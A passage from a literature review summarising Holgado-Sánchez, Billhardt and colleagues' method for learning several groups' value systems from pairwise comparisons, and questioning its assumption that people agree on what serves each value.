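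Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, address the number of groups directly. Their method uses the Bradley–Terry formula to learn several value systems from people's pairwise comparisons. It rewards value systems that predict their members' choices well, but also requires different groups' systems to lead to different choices, so splitting a group without good reason makes the result worse. They assume that everyone in a society agrees on what serves each value and differs only in how much weight to give it. That may be reasonable for the train journeys they tested, since people can largely agree on which route is faster or cheaper. The assumption would not suit the dispute over guns and security, in which people may give security the same weight and still want opposite laws.
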